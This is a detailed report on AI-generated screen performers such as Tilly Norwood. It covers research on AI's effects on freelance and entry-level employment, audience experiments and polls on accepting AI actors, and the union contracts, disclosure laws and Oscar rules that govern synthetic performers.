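The method works only if both kinds of work would have followed the same path without AI. In Los Angeles, for example, shooting days fell by 21.5% for commercials and by 39.9% for reality television. Using reality television as the comparison would imply that AI had increased the filming of commercials by 18 percentage points. The more sensible conclusion is that reality television had its own problems and makes a poor comparison.

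Online freelance markets suit the method much better because they list thousands of similar small jobs and clients can change their minds within days. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu analysed nearly 1.4 million job posts on a large freelance platform from July 2021 to July 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work requiring more manual effort. After the release of image generators such as Midjourney, posts for graphic design and 3D modelling fell by 17% relative to the same kind of manual work.

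The study's comparison group included video and audio services because AI could do little of that work in 2023. The results therefore provide no evidence about video itself, but they suggest how quickly clients switch once a tool becomes good enough. Researchers repeating the study today would need a different comparison group.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found a smaller effect on the platform Upwork in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). After ChatGPT's release, freelancers in the most affected occupations got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than other freelancers. One likely reason for the difference is that Demirci and colleagues counted advertisements, whereas this study followed people already working on the platform, who could apply for other kinds of work when one kind became scarce.

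Hui and colleagues also found that a record of high-quality work did not protect freelancers. This is a reason not to assume that AI will harm only the least accomplished performers, although film stars differ from freelancers with excellent reviews because their names sell tickets.

Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied a marketplace for stock images in *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025). After the site allowed AI-generated images, the number of images on offer and total sales both rose, but the number of artists selling work made without AI fell by almost a quarter. Van der Velden's critics fear that acting will likewise become a larger market with fewer of its original workers.

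### Payroll records

Freelance jobs are easy to cut, so regular employment might respond differently. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, to compare occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could do. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations.

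The researchers compared people within the same company, so a general slump at one employer can't explain the result. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks and were largely absent where they used it to help with their own work.

*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI to official records of their pay and hours. Many of the workers used chatbots, often with their employers' encouragement, but the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out an average effect larger than about 1%.

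The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because an average across all ages can stay flat while employers hire fewer beginners, and Danish employers may have responded more slowly than American ones. The data in both studies end in 2025 or earlier, and AI has become much more capable since then.

If the American pattern applied to the screen, people trying to enter the profession would lose out first. Actors usually start with small parts, and those would be the easiest for producers to generate. An industry could keep all its established actors for years while hiring fewer new ones, and the total number of actors would hardly change at first.

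### How closely this evidence fits screen acting

Voice work is the part of acting most like the freelance markets in these studies. A client can commission a narration online and receive a sound file without ever meeting the performer, so using a voice generator instead changes very little else about the job. The same is true of presenters in training videos and cheap online advertisements. Demand for writers and designers fell by around a fifth within months, and it is reasonable to expect similar losses for this kind of work.

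The effect on extras is harder to judge. AI can generate them easily, but film productions take months to plan and often operate under union contracts, so any change should come more slowly than on a freelance website. Leading actors resemble the workers in these studies least, because their names help to sell a film.

The payroll studies are weaker evidence about actors because they rank occupations by what language models can do with text, such as drafting a lawyer's letter, and performing a scene isn't a text task. The same records may be more informative about other people on a production, such as script readers, publicists and junior accountants.

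China's short-drama industry would provide a closer test, because producers there already use AI-generated performers commercially. The series have very short episodes made for phones, small budgets and little reliance on stars. As in Los Angeles, a fall in actors' bookings would not be enough to show that AI was the cause. A more informative test would compare fantasy series, where AI can replace costly sets and effects, with domestic dramas, which are already cheap to film. If bookings fell much further in fantasy, AI would be the likely explanation. A count of new AI production jobs at the same companies would show how much of the lost work had been replaced.

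## Experiments and surveys on whether audiences accept AI performers

No one can yet isolate the effect of AI performers in employment figures, partly because few producers outside China have tried to sell a film or series with one. How many jobs such productions create or eliminate will depend on whether people watch them.

If nobody pays to see Tilly Norwood, Particle6's new jobs will last only as long as investors and advertising clients support them, and actors will lose little work to the character. If viewers accept AI leads as readily as human ones, studios can make many more films with AI leads and hire more people to make them, but they will need fewer actors. Hume (2025) warned in *Would you watch a film with an AI actor?* that entry-level and mid-level acting jobs could vanish in that case.

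### Reactions to AI-generated faces and video

Viewers who dislike an AI performer may be reacting to what they see or to knowing that AI made it. *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026) separates these two effects using headshots, which 817 American adults rated believing they were social media profile pictures. Some were professional photographs and others were AI-generated images of the same people, and the researchers varied whether they told participants that an image came from AI. Participants rated the AI-generated images as higher in quality than the photographs, but gave lower ratings when told that an image came from AI.

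Other research on still faces has had similar results. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that people can no longer tell AI-generated portraits from photographs, and that participants in one study found the generated faces more trustworthy. In another study it reviews, participants judged white AI faces to be human more often than they did real human faces, and those who made the most mistakes were also the most confident.

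Video is harder to fake. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers compared AI-generated clips with real ones of the kind that people post online, and reliably picked out the synthetic clip. They were most accurate when they had visual cues. The task was easier than spotting AI in a cinema, where viewers have no real version for comparison. But an acted scene is also harder for the software to generate than a casual home video. Guy Ronen, an executive at the AI company Arcana Labs, told TheWrap in March 2026 that live action was still a challenge, particularly the nuances of an actor's performance.

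An extra in a crowd scene may be visible for two seconds and say nothing, which is closer to a portrait than a performance. A leading character has to hold the viewer's attention in close-up for an hour or more. This evidence suggests that viewers would still notice an AI lead long after they had stopped noticing AI extras.

### Reactions to the AI label

People respond less warmly to the same work when they think AI made it. *Creativity and aesthetic evaluation of AI-generated artworks* reviews research in which participants reported stronger emotions from the same video art or music when they believed the artist was human. Researchers at Stanford University and Reed College found that people engaged less deeply with music labelled as AI, even when a human had composed it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US consumers are ‘more wary than willing’ to engage with AI*.

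The effect may be stronger among professionals than among the public. *PaperTok* (2026) tested short AI-generated videos about scientific research. After learning how the videos were made, 36% of the general audience trusted them less, compared with 67% of the researchers who took part. If film is similar, actors' anger at Norwood is a poor guide to how ordinary viewers feel.

Labels also seem to affect opinions more than behaviour. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. But in other studies it covers, labelling social media posts as AI-generated barely changed people's intention to engage with them. Liking a post is free, however, so those results may not apply to buying a cinema ticket.

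The experiment closest to film, reported in *The reel deal*, found no penalty for AI. In it, 500 people read AI-generated film pitches, each with a synopsis, director, leading cast, genre, rating and running time. The researchers told half of them about the AI. The two halves expected to enjoy the films about equally and were about equally likely to want to watch them, according to ScreenHub's *Generative AI use won’t stop films from winning an Oscar*. With roughly 250 people in each half, the experiment could have missed a small difference, but probably not a large one.

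It is weak evidence about Norwood, though, because the pitches implied human directors and casts. Participants accepted AI as a source of ideas but did not watch it act.

Norwood also can't avoid the AI label, because the character is famous for being AI. A generated extra has no label unless the producer adds one, and Stat Significant's *How Much AI Will Audiences Accept in Music and Movies?* points out that viewers can't object to an AI actor they don't recognise as AI. The penalty therefore applies mainly to AI stars. Producers who quietly replace background performers largely avoid it, except where rules require disclosure.

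None of these experiments compared an AI actor with a human in the same scene. The Reality Bending Lab has designed a study that isolates the effect of the label by showing people silent film clips, all human-made, and describing some as AI-generated. To measure the effect of the image as well, researchers would need human and AI versions of the same performance, which Particle6 could supply from its motion-capture recordings. Researchers could then show the original and the Norwood version to different groups, each with and without a label.

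### What viewers tell pollsters

The National Research Group, a market research firm, conducted the best-known survey on AI actors with TheWrap, which reported the results in March 2026. Of the people surveyed, 56% said AI actors would never be as good as human ones, while 7% thought they already were. The other 37% presumably expected AI to catch up or weren't sure.

Respondents to that question were predicting quality, and people often watch films with mediocre acting. NRG also asked how AI would affect people's interest in different kinds of entertainment, and the largest group usually said it would make no difference.

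YouGov (2025) asked 5,382 British adults on 8 October 2025 whether they would be more or less likely to watch a live-action film "if you knew one of the characters was played by an AI-generated actor". Christian Nordqvist (2026) reported in *Will Hollywood’s next movie star be AI?* that 60% said less likely, 5% said more likely and 21% said it would make no difference.

American answers were slightly milder. For *AI and Filmmaking* (2025), YouGov asked 1,106 adults whether an AI-generated character in a live-action film would "increase or decrease your interest in watching it". 53% said it would decrease their interest, 6% said it would increase it, and 26% said it would make no difference. The table shows how the answers varied by age.

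| Age | Less interested | More interested | Call it unacceptable for AI to play a human's role | Think they could spot an AI character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 59% | 7% | 76% | 61% |
| 30–44 | 44% | 12% | 56% | 46% |
| 45–64 | 56% | 4% | 65% | 39% |
| 65 and over | 53% | 0% | 67% | 22% |

Each age group contained only 200 to 310 people, so the six-point gap in lost interest between the youngest and oldest could be due to chance. People aged 30 to 44 probably do hold milder views than the other groups. The under-30s were the most confident that they could spot an AI character, but the research on faces suggests that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

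People seem to object much more when a question mentions replacing actors. In the same survey, 33% accepted using AI to generate all of a film's visuals and sound from a human-written script, but only 11% accepted replacing all the actors with AI-generated characters, even though the first kind of film would usually have no actors on screen either.

Acceptance also depends on the role. YouGov (2026) polled 2,012 British adults in July about AI-generated actors in advertisements. It found that 44% considered them acceptable as background characters, 38% for entertainment or storytelling and 23% for demonstrating a product. Of those who had seen such advertisements, 76% disliked the AI actors and 68% found them less convincing than humans. But people can only judge the actors they recognized as AI, so these last two figures leave out the most convincing ones.

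Other surveys find the same preference for AI in supporting tasks. Luminate's *U.S. Consumers Are Most Uncomfortable With AI Actors and Screenplays* (2026) found that consumers were most uncomfortable with digital replicas and synthetic performers, while more were comfortable than uncomfortable with AI in sound effects, visual effects and animation. About a third were indifferent to each use. According to Christian Nordqvist, Deloitte found that nearly 40% of entertainment fans would accept clearly labelled AI content, though the question covered music, games and social media as well as streaming.

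### Whether younger viewers are more accepting

Hume suggested that a generation raised on streaming might care less whether an actor is real. Polls have produced conflicting results on this, partly because they group young people differently.

According to Music Business Worldwide's account of Luminate's July 2026 report, Americans aged 13 to 17 were more interested in every kind of AI-assisted entertainment than put off by it. People aged 55 and over were the most negative. For films and television with AI-written scripts, the gap between the teenagers and people aged 18 to 24 was 58 percentage points. That is a very large difference between neighbouring age groups, and it needs confirming.

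*Young audiences favor new actors over influencers in UCLA survey* (Joseph Nordqvist, 2026) describes a survey connected with the University of California, Los Angeles, that asked about 1,500 Americans aged 10 to 24 which media can tell a story. Of the respondents, 41.3% chose AI and 70.2% chose films. They were slightly more likely to want a new actor in a leading role (39.8%) than a known one (38.2%). Being unknown may therefore not be a handicap for Norwood with this audience, but the same is true of young human actors, who don't face the objection to AI.

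NRG polled audiences on the subject again for Cheng (2026), *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*. Nearly two-thirds of Generation Z, now in their teens and twenties, considered it unacceptable to create main characters with AI, according to a Russian summary of the article, Фильм Про's *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»*. Yet 39% had some interest in films with AI elements, a higher share than among millennials or Generation X. Many young people may therefore accept AI visual effects but reject an AI lead. YouGov's results fit only the rejection of AI leads, since its under-30s were also the age group least willing to accept AI visual effects.

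### What people say and what they choose

In the polls, more than half of viewers said an AI character would put them off, while in the pitch experiment, mentioning AI did not reduce interest. AI's different roles in the studies explain much of this gap, and so do the different methods. A pollster who asks "would you watch a film with an AI actor?" gives people only AI to consider, whereas someone choosing a film also considers the story, the price and what their friends want to see.

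People can also rate something highly and still not choose it. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports this pattern for supportive messages. Viewers might similarly admire an AI performance in a test and then buy a ticket for something else, so we can't assume that polls always understate demand.

The polls were also badly timed for measuring settled opinions. YouGov surveyed Americans from 2 to 5 October 2025, within a week of the unions condemning Norwood, and Britons three days later. Some respondents may have been repeating what they had just read.

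Even if the polls are right, an AI film doesn't need to please most people. Suppose a conventional film would just earn back its costs. If AI reduces the cost by half, the film can lose half its audience and still break even. In general, it breaks even if

share of audience lost = share of cost saved

Suppose everyone in the British poll who said "less likely" stayed away, and a film that would otherwise have broken even lost 60% of its audience. It would lose money if AI cut its costs by 50%, break even at 60%, and earn four times its cost at 90%. Van der Velden or her company has quoted all three savings. This calculation overstates the savings by assuming that marketing gets cheaper too, and overstates the lost audience by assuming that nobody who said "less likely" would watch. But it shows how AI films could become profitable, and take work from actors, even if most viewers disliked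 the idea.

Ticket sales will be better evidence than any of this. An AI-generated science-fiction film, *Gods Don't Give Gifts*, was due to open in American cinemas on 4 December 2026, according to Фильм Про. Eli Roth's recent horror film *Ice Cream Man*, which included an AI-generated animated segment, is less informative about demand. A 22-year-old viewer told Cheng the segment was "really off-putting", but he noticed it only once he was in the cinema, so his ticket still counted towards the box office.

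### Norwood's followers and reviews

Norwood had more than 60,000 Instagram followers by 12 October 2025, according to USC's *AI Actors Enter Hollywood* (2025). The Zurich announcement had put the character in newspapers around the world two weeks earlier. Lil Miquela, a computer-generated influencer, has 2.3 million followers on the same site, so a synthetic character can attract a large audience for free posts.

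Following an account is a weak sign of wanting to see a film. If those 60,000 followers had each bought a $15 ticket, sales would have totaled $900,000, while most of the projects van der Velden has reportedly discussed have budgets of $10 million to $50 million. The number of followers may have grown since, but many probably follow out of curiosity, including journalists, actors and people who dislike the character.

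View counts have the same problem, because someone who watches a clip to mock it adds a view just as a fan does, and new criticism sends more people to look. EMARKETER's *AI actress Tilly Norwood won’t be Hollywood’s next big star* found the comments on Particle6's announcement video full of mockery. Van der Velden seems content with either kind of attention. She told Halliwell she was glad the character was entertaining people "whether it's positively or negatively". That is reasonable for a talking point, but a feature film needs viewers who stay for 90 minutes and recommend it to others.

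Critics at the Guardian, PC Gamer and The A.V. Club all disliked "AI Commissioner", and van der Velden acknowledged to TheWrap that the early videos were rough. These reviews are weak evidence of how *Misaligned* will look, because they judged a two-minute sketch made with the tools of mid-2025. It is also hard to tell how much the AI performer contributed to the poor reception, since ChatGPT drafted the script and critics might have disliked it with a human cast too.

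Van der Velden told the Dutch press about many role offers for Norwood, which are evidence that producers are interested. The producers may expect an audience, or they may want the publicity.

### Whether viewers can care about an AI character

SAG-AFTRA said in a statement on 30 September 2025 that Norwood had no life experience or emotion to draw on, and that "audiences aren't interested in watching computer-generated content untethered from the human experience". The New York Sun's *AI ‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood to Lead First Feature Film* repeated those words in July 2026, after Particle6 announced *Misaligned*. Later that month, van der Velden told Halliwell that people had already "empathized with animated and all sorts of made-up characters", and rejected the idea that they wouldn't empathize with Norwood.

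The union's claim that "audiences aren't interested" matches what most people tell pollsters, but it is too sweeping. In the YouGov surveys, 26% of Britons and 32% of Americans said that an AI character would make no difference or would make them more interested, which is a large potential market. The union's phrase "untethered from the human experience" also describes some of Norwood's later work poorly, because van der Velden supplied the movements and expressions in the music video herself.

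She is right that a character needn't be real to move people, since people cry at cartoons. But cartoons usually have human voices and animators, and viewers know it. The experiments on video art and music found that believing a work came from AI weakened the emotion it aroused. Some viewers could probably still care about Norwood, though fewer or less deeply than if they believed a person was behind the performance.

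Viewers also seem to treat animation and human-looking characters differently. In Luminate's survey, respondents comfortable with AI in animation outnumbered those uncomfortable with it by seven percentage points, while synthetic performers were among the least-liked uses. Van der Velden's comparison therefore supports the talking dogs in *Storm Dogs* better than it supports Norwood. If Van der Velden wants viewers to sympathize with Norwood as they do with animated characters, telling them more about the motion-capture actor might help. That would also give human performers a larger part in her productions.

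### How quickly these results will date

Findings about how AI performers look on screen will become outdated first. The observers in *Real or Synthetic?* watched clips made no later than early 2026, and video generators have improved since. Jeffrey Katzenberg, who co-founded DreamWorks, said in autumn 2026 that AI output had been "slop" until the previous couple of months, according to TechRadar's *We don’t see AI as a replacement for human actors*. He was launching an AI studio at the time and had a reason to say so, but AI output is clearly improving. People who told YouGov in 2025 that they could spot an AI character may already be wrong.

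Reactions to the label could last much longer, because a more realistic performance is still AI-generated. Luminate found that interest in AI-written films and series fell in every generation between May and November 2025, while the tools improved. Attitudes might soften as AI becomes familiar, especially if today's teenagers keep their views as they grow up. Until then, better video will help producers most in small parts, where viewers don't notice or ask who is performing.

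## Union agreements and laws on the use of AI performers

Unions and governments can require a producer to disclose, justify or pay for the use of an AI-generated extra, even one that viewers might not notice. Some of the most detailed rules are in the contracts that SAG-AFTRA negotiates with American studios and advertisers. These contracts allow synthetic performers but make it slower, riskier or more expensive to use one in place of a hired actor.

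### What SAG-AFTRA told producers

In its statement of 30 September 2025, the union warned producers that have signed its contracts that these "require notice and bargaining whenever a synthetic performer is going to be used", according to Broadcast's *US actors union says it is ‘opposed to the replacement of human’*.

In the same statement, SAG-AFTRA (2025) said that Tilly Norwood "is not an actor". This is partly a legal point, because both sides of the union's advertising contract acknowledge that "performer" has only ever meant a human. A producer therefore can't meet a duty to hire union performers by casting a computer-generated character. Van der Velden replied that AI was "a new paintbrush", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union* (2025).

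A new film and television contract with stricter terms on synthetic performers had been in force for less than a week when Particle6 announced *Misaligned* in July 2026.

### What a studio must do before using a synthetic performer

The duty to notify the union and bargain dates from the 2023 contract, which followed a 118-day strike. SAG-AFTRA's bulletin to members, *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024), explained that the two sides would bargain over "appropriate consideration", which could include things other than money. The contract set no price, and the union knew of no widespread plans to use synthetic performers.

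The new contract runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. It calls these characters "Synthetics", and a character counts as one only if it meets all the conditions listed in the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026):

- Generative AI created it.
- The producer has hired no human for the role.
- The producer intends it to give the clear impression of a human performer, and it does.
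- Nobody would recognise it as a particular real performer.
- No human supplies its voice.

Norwood seems to meet these conditions when software supplies both the movements and the voice. But if an actor controls the character through motion capture, a producer could argue that a human has been hired for the role. If a human voices it, the character is not a Synthetic. A studio could therefore avoid the rule by paying one actor to voice the character. The rule would also not cover the talking dogs in *Storm Dogs*, because nobody would mistake them for human performers.

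A studio bound by the contract that wanted to cast a character like Norwood would have to take these steps:

1. Establish what the character is. If it resembles a real performer, the rules on digital replicas apply, including those on consent and pay.
2. Check how the team made it. If they prompted the software with a performer's name and a facial feature, and the result has recognisably that person's eyes, nose, ears or mouth, the studio needs the performer's consent and must bargain with them.
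3. Notify the union and bargain, following a set schedule.
4. Show that the character brings "significant additional value" to the film, compared with a human actor and also with a digital replica of one.
5. Prepare for arbitration. If the studio breaks its commitments, the union can seek damages that may exceed what an actor would have earned in the role.

Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. A producer would have to allow for that time when booking stages, locations and actors.

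The comparison with a replica is probably the strictest part. If a producer argued that a stunt was too dangerous for a human, a replica of a union actor could still perform it on screen, and that actor would have to consent and be paid. Crabtree-Ireland thinks this requirement greatly narrows the use of synthetic performers, because he sees little difference between what they and replicas can do.

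The agreement's weakest part is that the two sides never defined "significant additional value", so the meaning of that phrase will depend on the first few arbitrations. Producers have also agreed only that they "do not intend" to use a Synthetic in a human role without such value, which sounds softer than a promise not to.

Norwood might do better in such a case than most synthetic performers. Crabtree-Ireland has heard producers justify using a synthetic performer on the grounds that the character is also synthetic, and in *Misaligned* Norwood plays an AI that lives in a digital world. A studio would find it much harder to justify casting Norwood as a nurse in a hospital drama.

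The limit on using Synthetics covers only a role "that would otherwise be performed by a human". The dispute about jobs also depends on whether a human would have been hired without AI. If a film would never have been made without AI, its producer could argue that no human would otherwise have had the part. An arbitrator would then have to decide whether to believe the producer, who is usually the only party with the budget and the financing correspondence.

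### What happened to the "Tilly tax"

Before the 2026 contract talks, observers expected SAG-AFTRA to propose that producers using a synthetic performer pay what a union member would have earned in the role into a fund. This became known as the "Tilly tax". *Actors union is bargaining for ‘Tilly tax’ on AI film characters* (Swezey, 2026) reported that the union was still bargaining for it in late March.

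The studios refused. Two studio sources told TheWrap that the payment was a nonstarter because studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical, and studios have always been reluctant to write rules for technology with no record of use. That is understandable, because nobody yet knows what a fair price would be. But the fee would have cost the studios nothing until they used synthetic performers, so they presumably wanted to keep the option of using them without paying it.

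The talks began on 9 February, broke off on 15 March and resumed on 27 April. The union and the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios, reached a deal on 2 May, according to AMPTP's *Deal Now Goes to SAG-AFTRA National Board for Review* (2026). The union got the "significant additional value" test and the right to arbitrate instead of a fixed fee. The deal also includes a principle "strongly favoring human performances", according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan*.

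Members ratified the contract on 4 June 2026, with 91.42% of votes in favour. Fuster (2026), in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, reported a turnout of 19.25%, so fewer than 18% of eligible members voted for it. The result is also weak evidence of what members thought of the AI terms in particular, because they voted on the whole package, which included pay rises and a merger of two pension plans.

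### How a fee changes a producer's choice

Let W be an actor's pay, C the other costs of having the actor on set, such as travel and make-up, and G the cost of generating a synthetic performer. Without a fee, generating the character is cheaper if

G < W + C

A fee equal to the actor's pay adds W to the left-hand side, so the condition becomes

G < C

The fee cancels the saving on wages and leaves only the saving on everything else.

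For example, the new contract sets a minimum of $12,889 per episode for one type of guest role in a half-hour series, covering up to six days' work. Suppose having the actor on set costs another $4,000 and generating the character costs $6,000.

| | Hire the actor | Generate the character, no fee | Generate the character, with the "Tilly tax" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay or fee | $12,889 | $0 | $12,889 |
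| Other costs on set | $4,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Generating the character | $0 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $16,889 | $6,000 | $18,889 |

The fee turns a saving of $10,889 into an extra cost of $2,000, so a producer who cares only about money hires the actor. But if better tools cut the cost of generating the character to $2,000, the synthetic performer becomes cheaper again even with the fee. A fee equal to wages would therefore deter producers less as the technology improved, and a union would have to raise it to keep the same deterrent.

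The terms that SAG-AFTRA won deter producers from using synthetic performers by creating delay and uncertainty. If the month of bargaining costs the producer $5,000, the saving from using a synthetic performer falls from $10,889 to $5,889. If an arbitrator who ruled against the producer would award twice the actor's pay, or $25,778, the producer would lose money on average when the chance of an adverse ruling is above 23% ($5,889 ÷ $25,778). Crabtree-Ireland told TheWrap that the uncertainty companies feel "is itself a deterrent". The deterrent could weaken quickly, though, if producers won the first few cases.

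A fee can also eliminate jobs. If a producer can afford an episode only by generating one of its characters, a charge of $12,889 might stop the episode from being made, and the human cast and crew would lose their work. A fixed fee would apply both to that producer and to one who wanted to avoid paying an actor. The test in the 2026 contract can in principle distinguish between them, but the process is slower and less predictable.

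### The fee that advertisers already pay

Advertising already had something close to the Tilly tax. SAG-AFTRA's (2025) summary of its three-year commercials contract, which took effect on 1 April 2025, sets out what advertisers owe for synthetic performers.

The contract forbids a producer from using an AI performer "primarily or materially" to save money on performers. A producer who breaks this rule must pay what a human would have earned in the role. Even when the use is permitted, if the commercial also has at least one human performer on camera under the contract, the producer must pay 1.5 times the fee for a day's session, plus any of the usual fees for running the commercial that apply.

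Suppose a session pays $800 and the contract sets an on-camera fee of $3,400 for running the commercial on streaming services for 13 weeks. Excluding benefit contributions, an actor on minimum rates costs $4,200 and a synthetic performer costs $4,600 in fees, so the advertiser saves nothing on wages. Generating the footage costs extra. But the synthetic performer's fee depends on minimum rates, so replacing an actor who earns three times the minimum, or $12,600, would still save the advertiser $8,000 in fees.

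The fee goes to the union's benefit funds, which helps performers as a group, but the actor who would have played the part still has no job. Such a fee protects employment only when it leads the producer to hire a person instead.

If no human appears on camera under the contract, there is no set fee, and the producer must bargain over the amount. The rules are therefore least definite for commercials with an entirely AI-generated cast, even though these give actors the least work.

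This contract may matter more to Particle6's current business than the film agreement, because the studio makes AI characters for brands. Its definition of a producer includes advertisers and their agencies, so an American brand that has signed it could owe the fee for using an AI ambassador in a commercial, even if a London studio created the character.

### Why a London studio is in a different position

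SAG-AFTRA's contract binds the companies that sign it, and Particle6, a London studio, has not signed. It can therefore fill *Misaligned* with AI characters without notifying the union, proving that the characters add value or risking arbitration. The union can criticise the film but can't bring a claim against Particle6 under the contract.

SAG-AFTRA has more influence if the studio wants American actors. The union forbids its members to work for producers who have not signed its agreements, even abroad. Its rules also forbid members to let non-union productions use their digital replicas, according to its commercials summary. If Particle6 wanted union members for the human roles in *Storm Dogs*, it would probably have to sign a contract for that film and accept the union's rules on Synthetics.

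A Hollywood studio could also buy a finished film from Particle6. The summary of the 2026 terms covers producers who use a Synthetic but does not mention distributors who buy a film that already contains one. If the contract allows such purchases, studios could get films with AI leads from abroad without breaking their promises about their own productions, and American actors might lose work as a result.

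Very short dramas made for phones are another gap in actors' protection. A studio in the alliance can currently negotiate pay for them freely, and not all of the normal terms apply. The union can ask to discuss better terms once a studio is making these dramas beyond an experimental basis. If the talks fail, its remedy is to publish recommendations for people negotiating on their own. Producers in China already use AI performers commercially in this format, so American actors may need protection here first, even though it is weakest here.

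The new contract strengthens van der Velden's case for actors licensing their digital avatars. A studio that uses a replica it did not create, such as one the actor already owned, must now pay at least the minimum daily rate, plus residuals (payments for repeat showings) wherever a human performance would earn them. Under the previous contract, the actor had to negotiate the pay with no guaranteed minimum.

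### Equity's position in Britain

Equity, the union for British performers, has focused on consent and on where AI companies get their material. In October 2025 it threatened to organise a mass demand by members that technology and entertainment companies disclose the personal data they held about them. British data protection law gives everyone the right to request this information, and a company normally has a month to reply. A request can reveal whether a company holds an actor's photographs, but it doesn't entitle the actor to payment.

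In December 2025 Equity asked its film and television members whether they would refuse digital scanning on set to secure better protection against AI. About 99% of those who voted said yes, on a turnout of around 75%. The vote was indicative, so it did not authorise industrial action, but it strengthened the union's position in talks with Pact, the trade body for British producers.

Refusing to be scanned is a good way for actors to resist digital replicas, because a producer usually needs an actor's cooperation to make an accurate one. Refusing does little against synthetic performers, which a studio can create from written prompts without scanning anyone. Particle6 could make another character like Tilly Norwood even if every Equity member refused to be scanned.

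### New York's disclosure law

Laws also bind companies without union agreements. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law on synthetic performers in advertising in December 2025, with SAG-AFTRA's support, and it took effect in June 2026. Anyone who produces or creates an advertisement and actually knows it contains a synthetic performer must conspicuously disclose that. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

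The law leaves out a good deal:

- It does not cover films and series themselves. It also exempts advertisements for them if the synthetic performer appears in the advertisement as it does in the work, so a trailer for *Misaligned* would probably need no label.
- It exempts audio advertisements, although voice work is among the easiest kinds of performance to automate.
- It exempts the use of AI only to translate a human performer's words.
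- It does not require anyone's consent, pay any performer or limit how many synthetic performers an advertiser can use.

A fine of $1,000 is trivial for a national advertiser and less than many actors would earn from a commercial. The disclosure may do more than the fine to protect jobs, since many viewers dislike AI actors when they know they are watching one. An advertiser now has to weigh the money saved by using an AI-generated spokesperson against that reaction. But if the public gets used to the label, the law will protect very little work.

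### The Oscars

The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences, which awards the Oscars, announced in April 2025 that using generative AI would neither help nor harm a film's chances of a nomination. Voters were to consider how central a human was to the creative work. The rule had no specific provision for AI actors.

In May 2026 the Academy adopted stricter rules for the awards honouring that year's films. A role can compete for an acting award only if it appears in the film's credits and was "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". A fully generated Norwood performance would therefore be ineligible. A motion-capture performance is harder to classify, because a human supplies the movements and expressions while software supplies the face. Van der Velden could perhaps argue that she, rather than Norwood, should be eligible for such a performance.

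Under the rule, a film with an AI lead can still compete in other categories, and films with no chance of an award are unaffected. The rule gives producers of prestige dramas another reason to cast humans in leading roles, where they already had the strongest reasons to do so. It doesn't protect extras, because they don't win Oscars. *Misaligned* is unlikely to reach cinemas before 2027, so a later year's rules will probably apply to it.

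### Consent and payment for training

All these rules cover the use of a finished AI character. Critics also complain that AI companies trained the software on performers' work without consent or payment, but the union contracts offer only limited help with this.

Under the 2026 film and television contract, a studio must notify the union if it sells performances to an outside company to train a publicly available AI system. If the union asks, the studio must also discuss the licence and any payment, but the union can't veto the sale. The commercials contract requires producers to get the union's consent before anyone uses performances made under it for training. Neither contract binds the AI companies that had already collected films and photographs from the internet.

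Van der Velden's answer is that people have to accept that the tools were "trained on all of us". This partly reflects the limits of a small studio, since Particle6 did not build the video generators it uses and can't remove anyone's performances from them. Its rule against uploading copyrighted material without consent is worthwhile because it should stop staff from uploading a photograph of an actor and asking for a near copy. But the rule doesn't affect the material used to train the software before Particle6 subscribed.

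It would also be hard for one studio to pay everyone. If Particle6 had split the $60,000 that Norwood reportedly cost among SAG-AFTRA's roughly 160,000 members, each would have received about 38 cents, and performers outside the union nothing. It makes more sense for the AI companies to pay, since they earn money from every user and could buy licences from studios or from a body representing performers.

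Still, "we just have to accept" is too strong. In 2025, the AI company Moonvalley released a video generator that it said it had trained only on licensed footage. Such tools may be more expensive or less capable, but Particle6, which calls for rules on consent, could choose to use them. Her comparison with human directors, who don't pay for every film that influenced them, is also incomplete, because a company can sell what its software learned to millions of customers at once, while a director can make only one film at a time.

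### Briony Monroe's complaint

Monroe believes that Norwood copies her face and mannerisms, which is a narrower allegation than the general complaint about training. Equity supported her when she made the allegation public. Particle6 denied it, saying it had designed the character from scratch and did not use anyone's likeness without consent.

A resemblance could have arisen in several ways, and each would need different evidence. If someone at Particle6 used her photograph or name in a prompt, the company's records might show it. If her pictures were among the millions that trained the image generator, only the generator's maker could confirm this, and even then it would be hard to show that they shaped this particular face. The likeness could also be a coincidence, since Van der Velden's team settled on a conventionally attractive young woman with brown hair, and many real people look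 something like that.

British law offers Monroe limited help because it gives people no general right to control the use of their image. Performers have rights over recordings of their performances, but not over a manner of smiling or turning the head. A claim for passing off would usually require her to show that the character had misled the public into thinking she was connected with it or had endorsed it, which is difficult for an actor who isn't widely known. Data protection law may give her the best claim if Particle6 did use her photographs.

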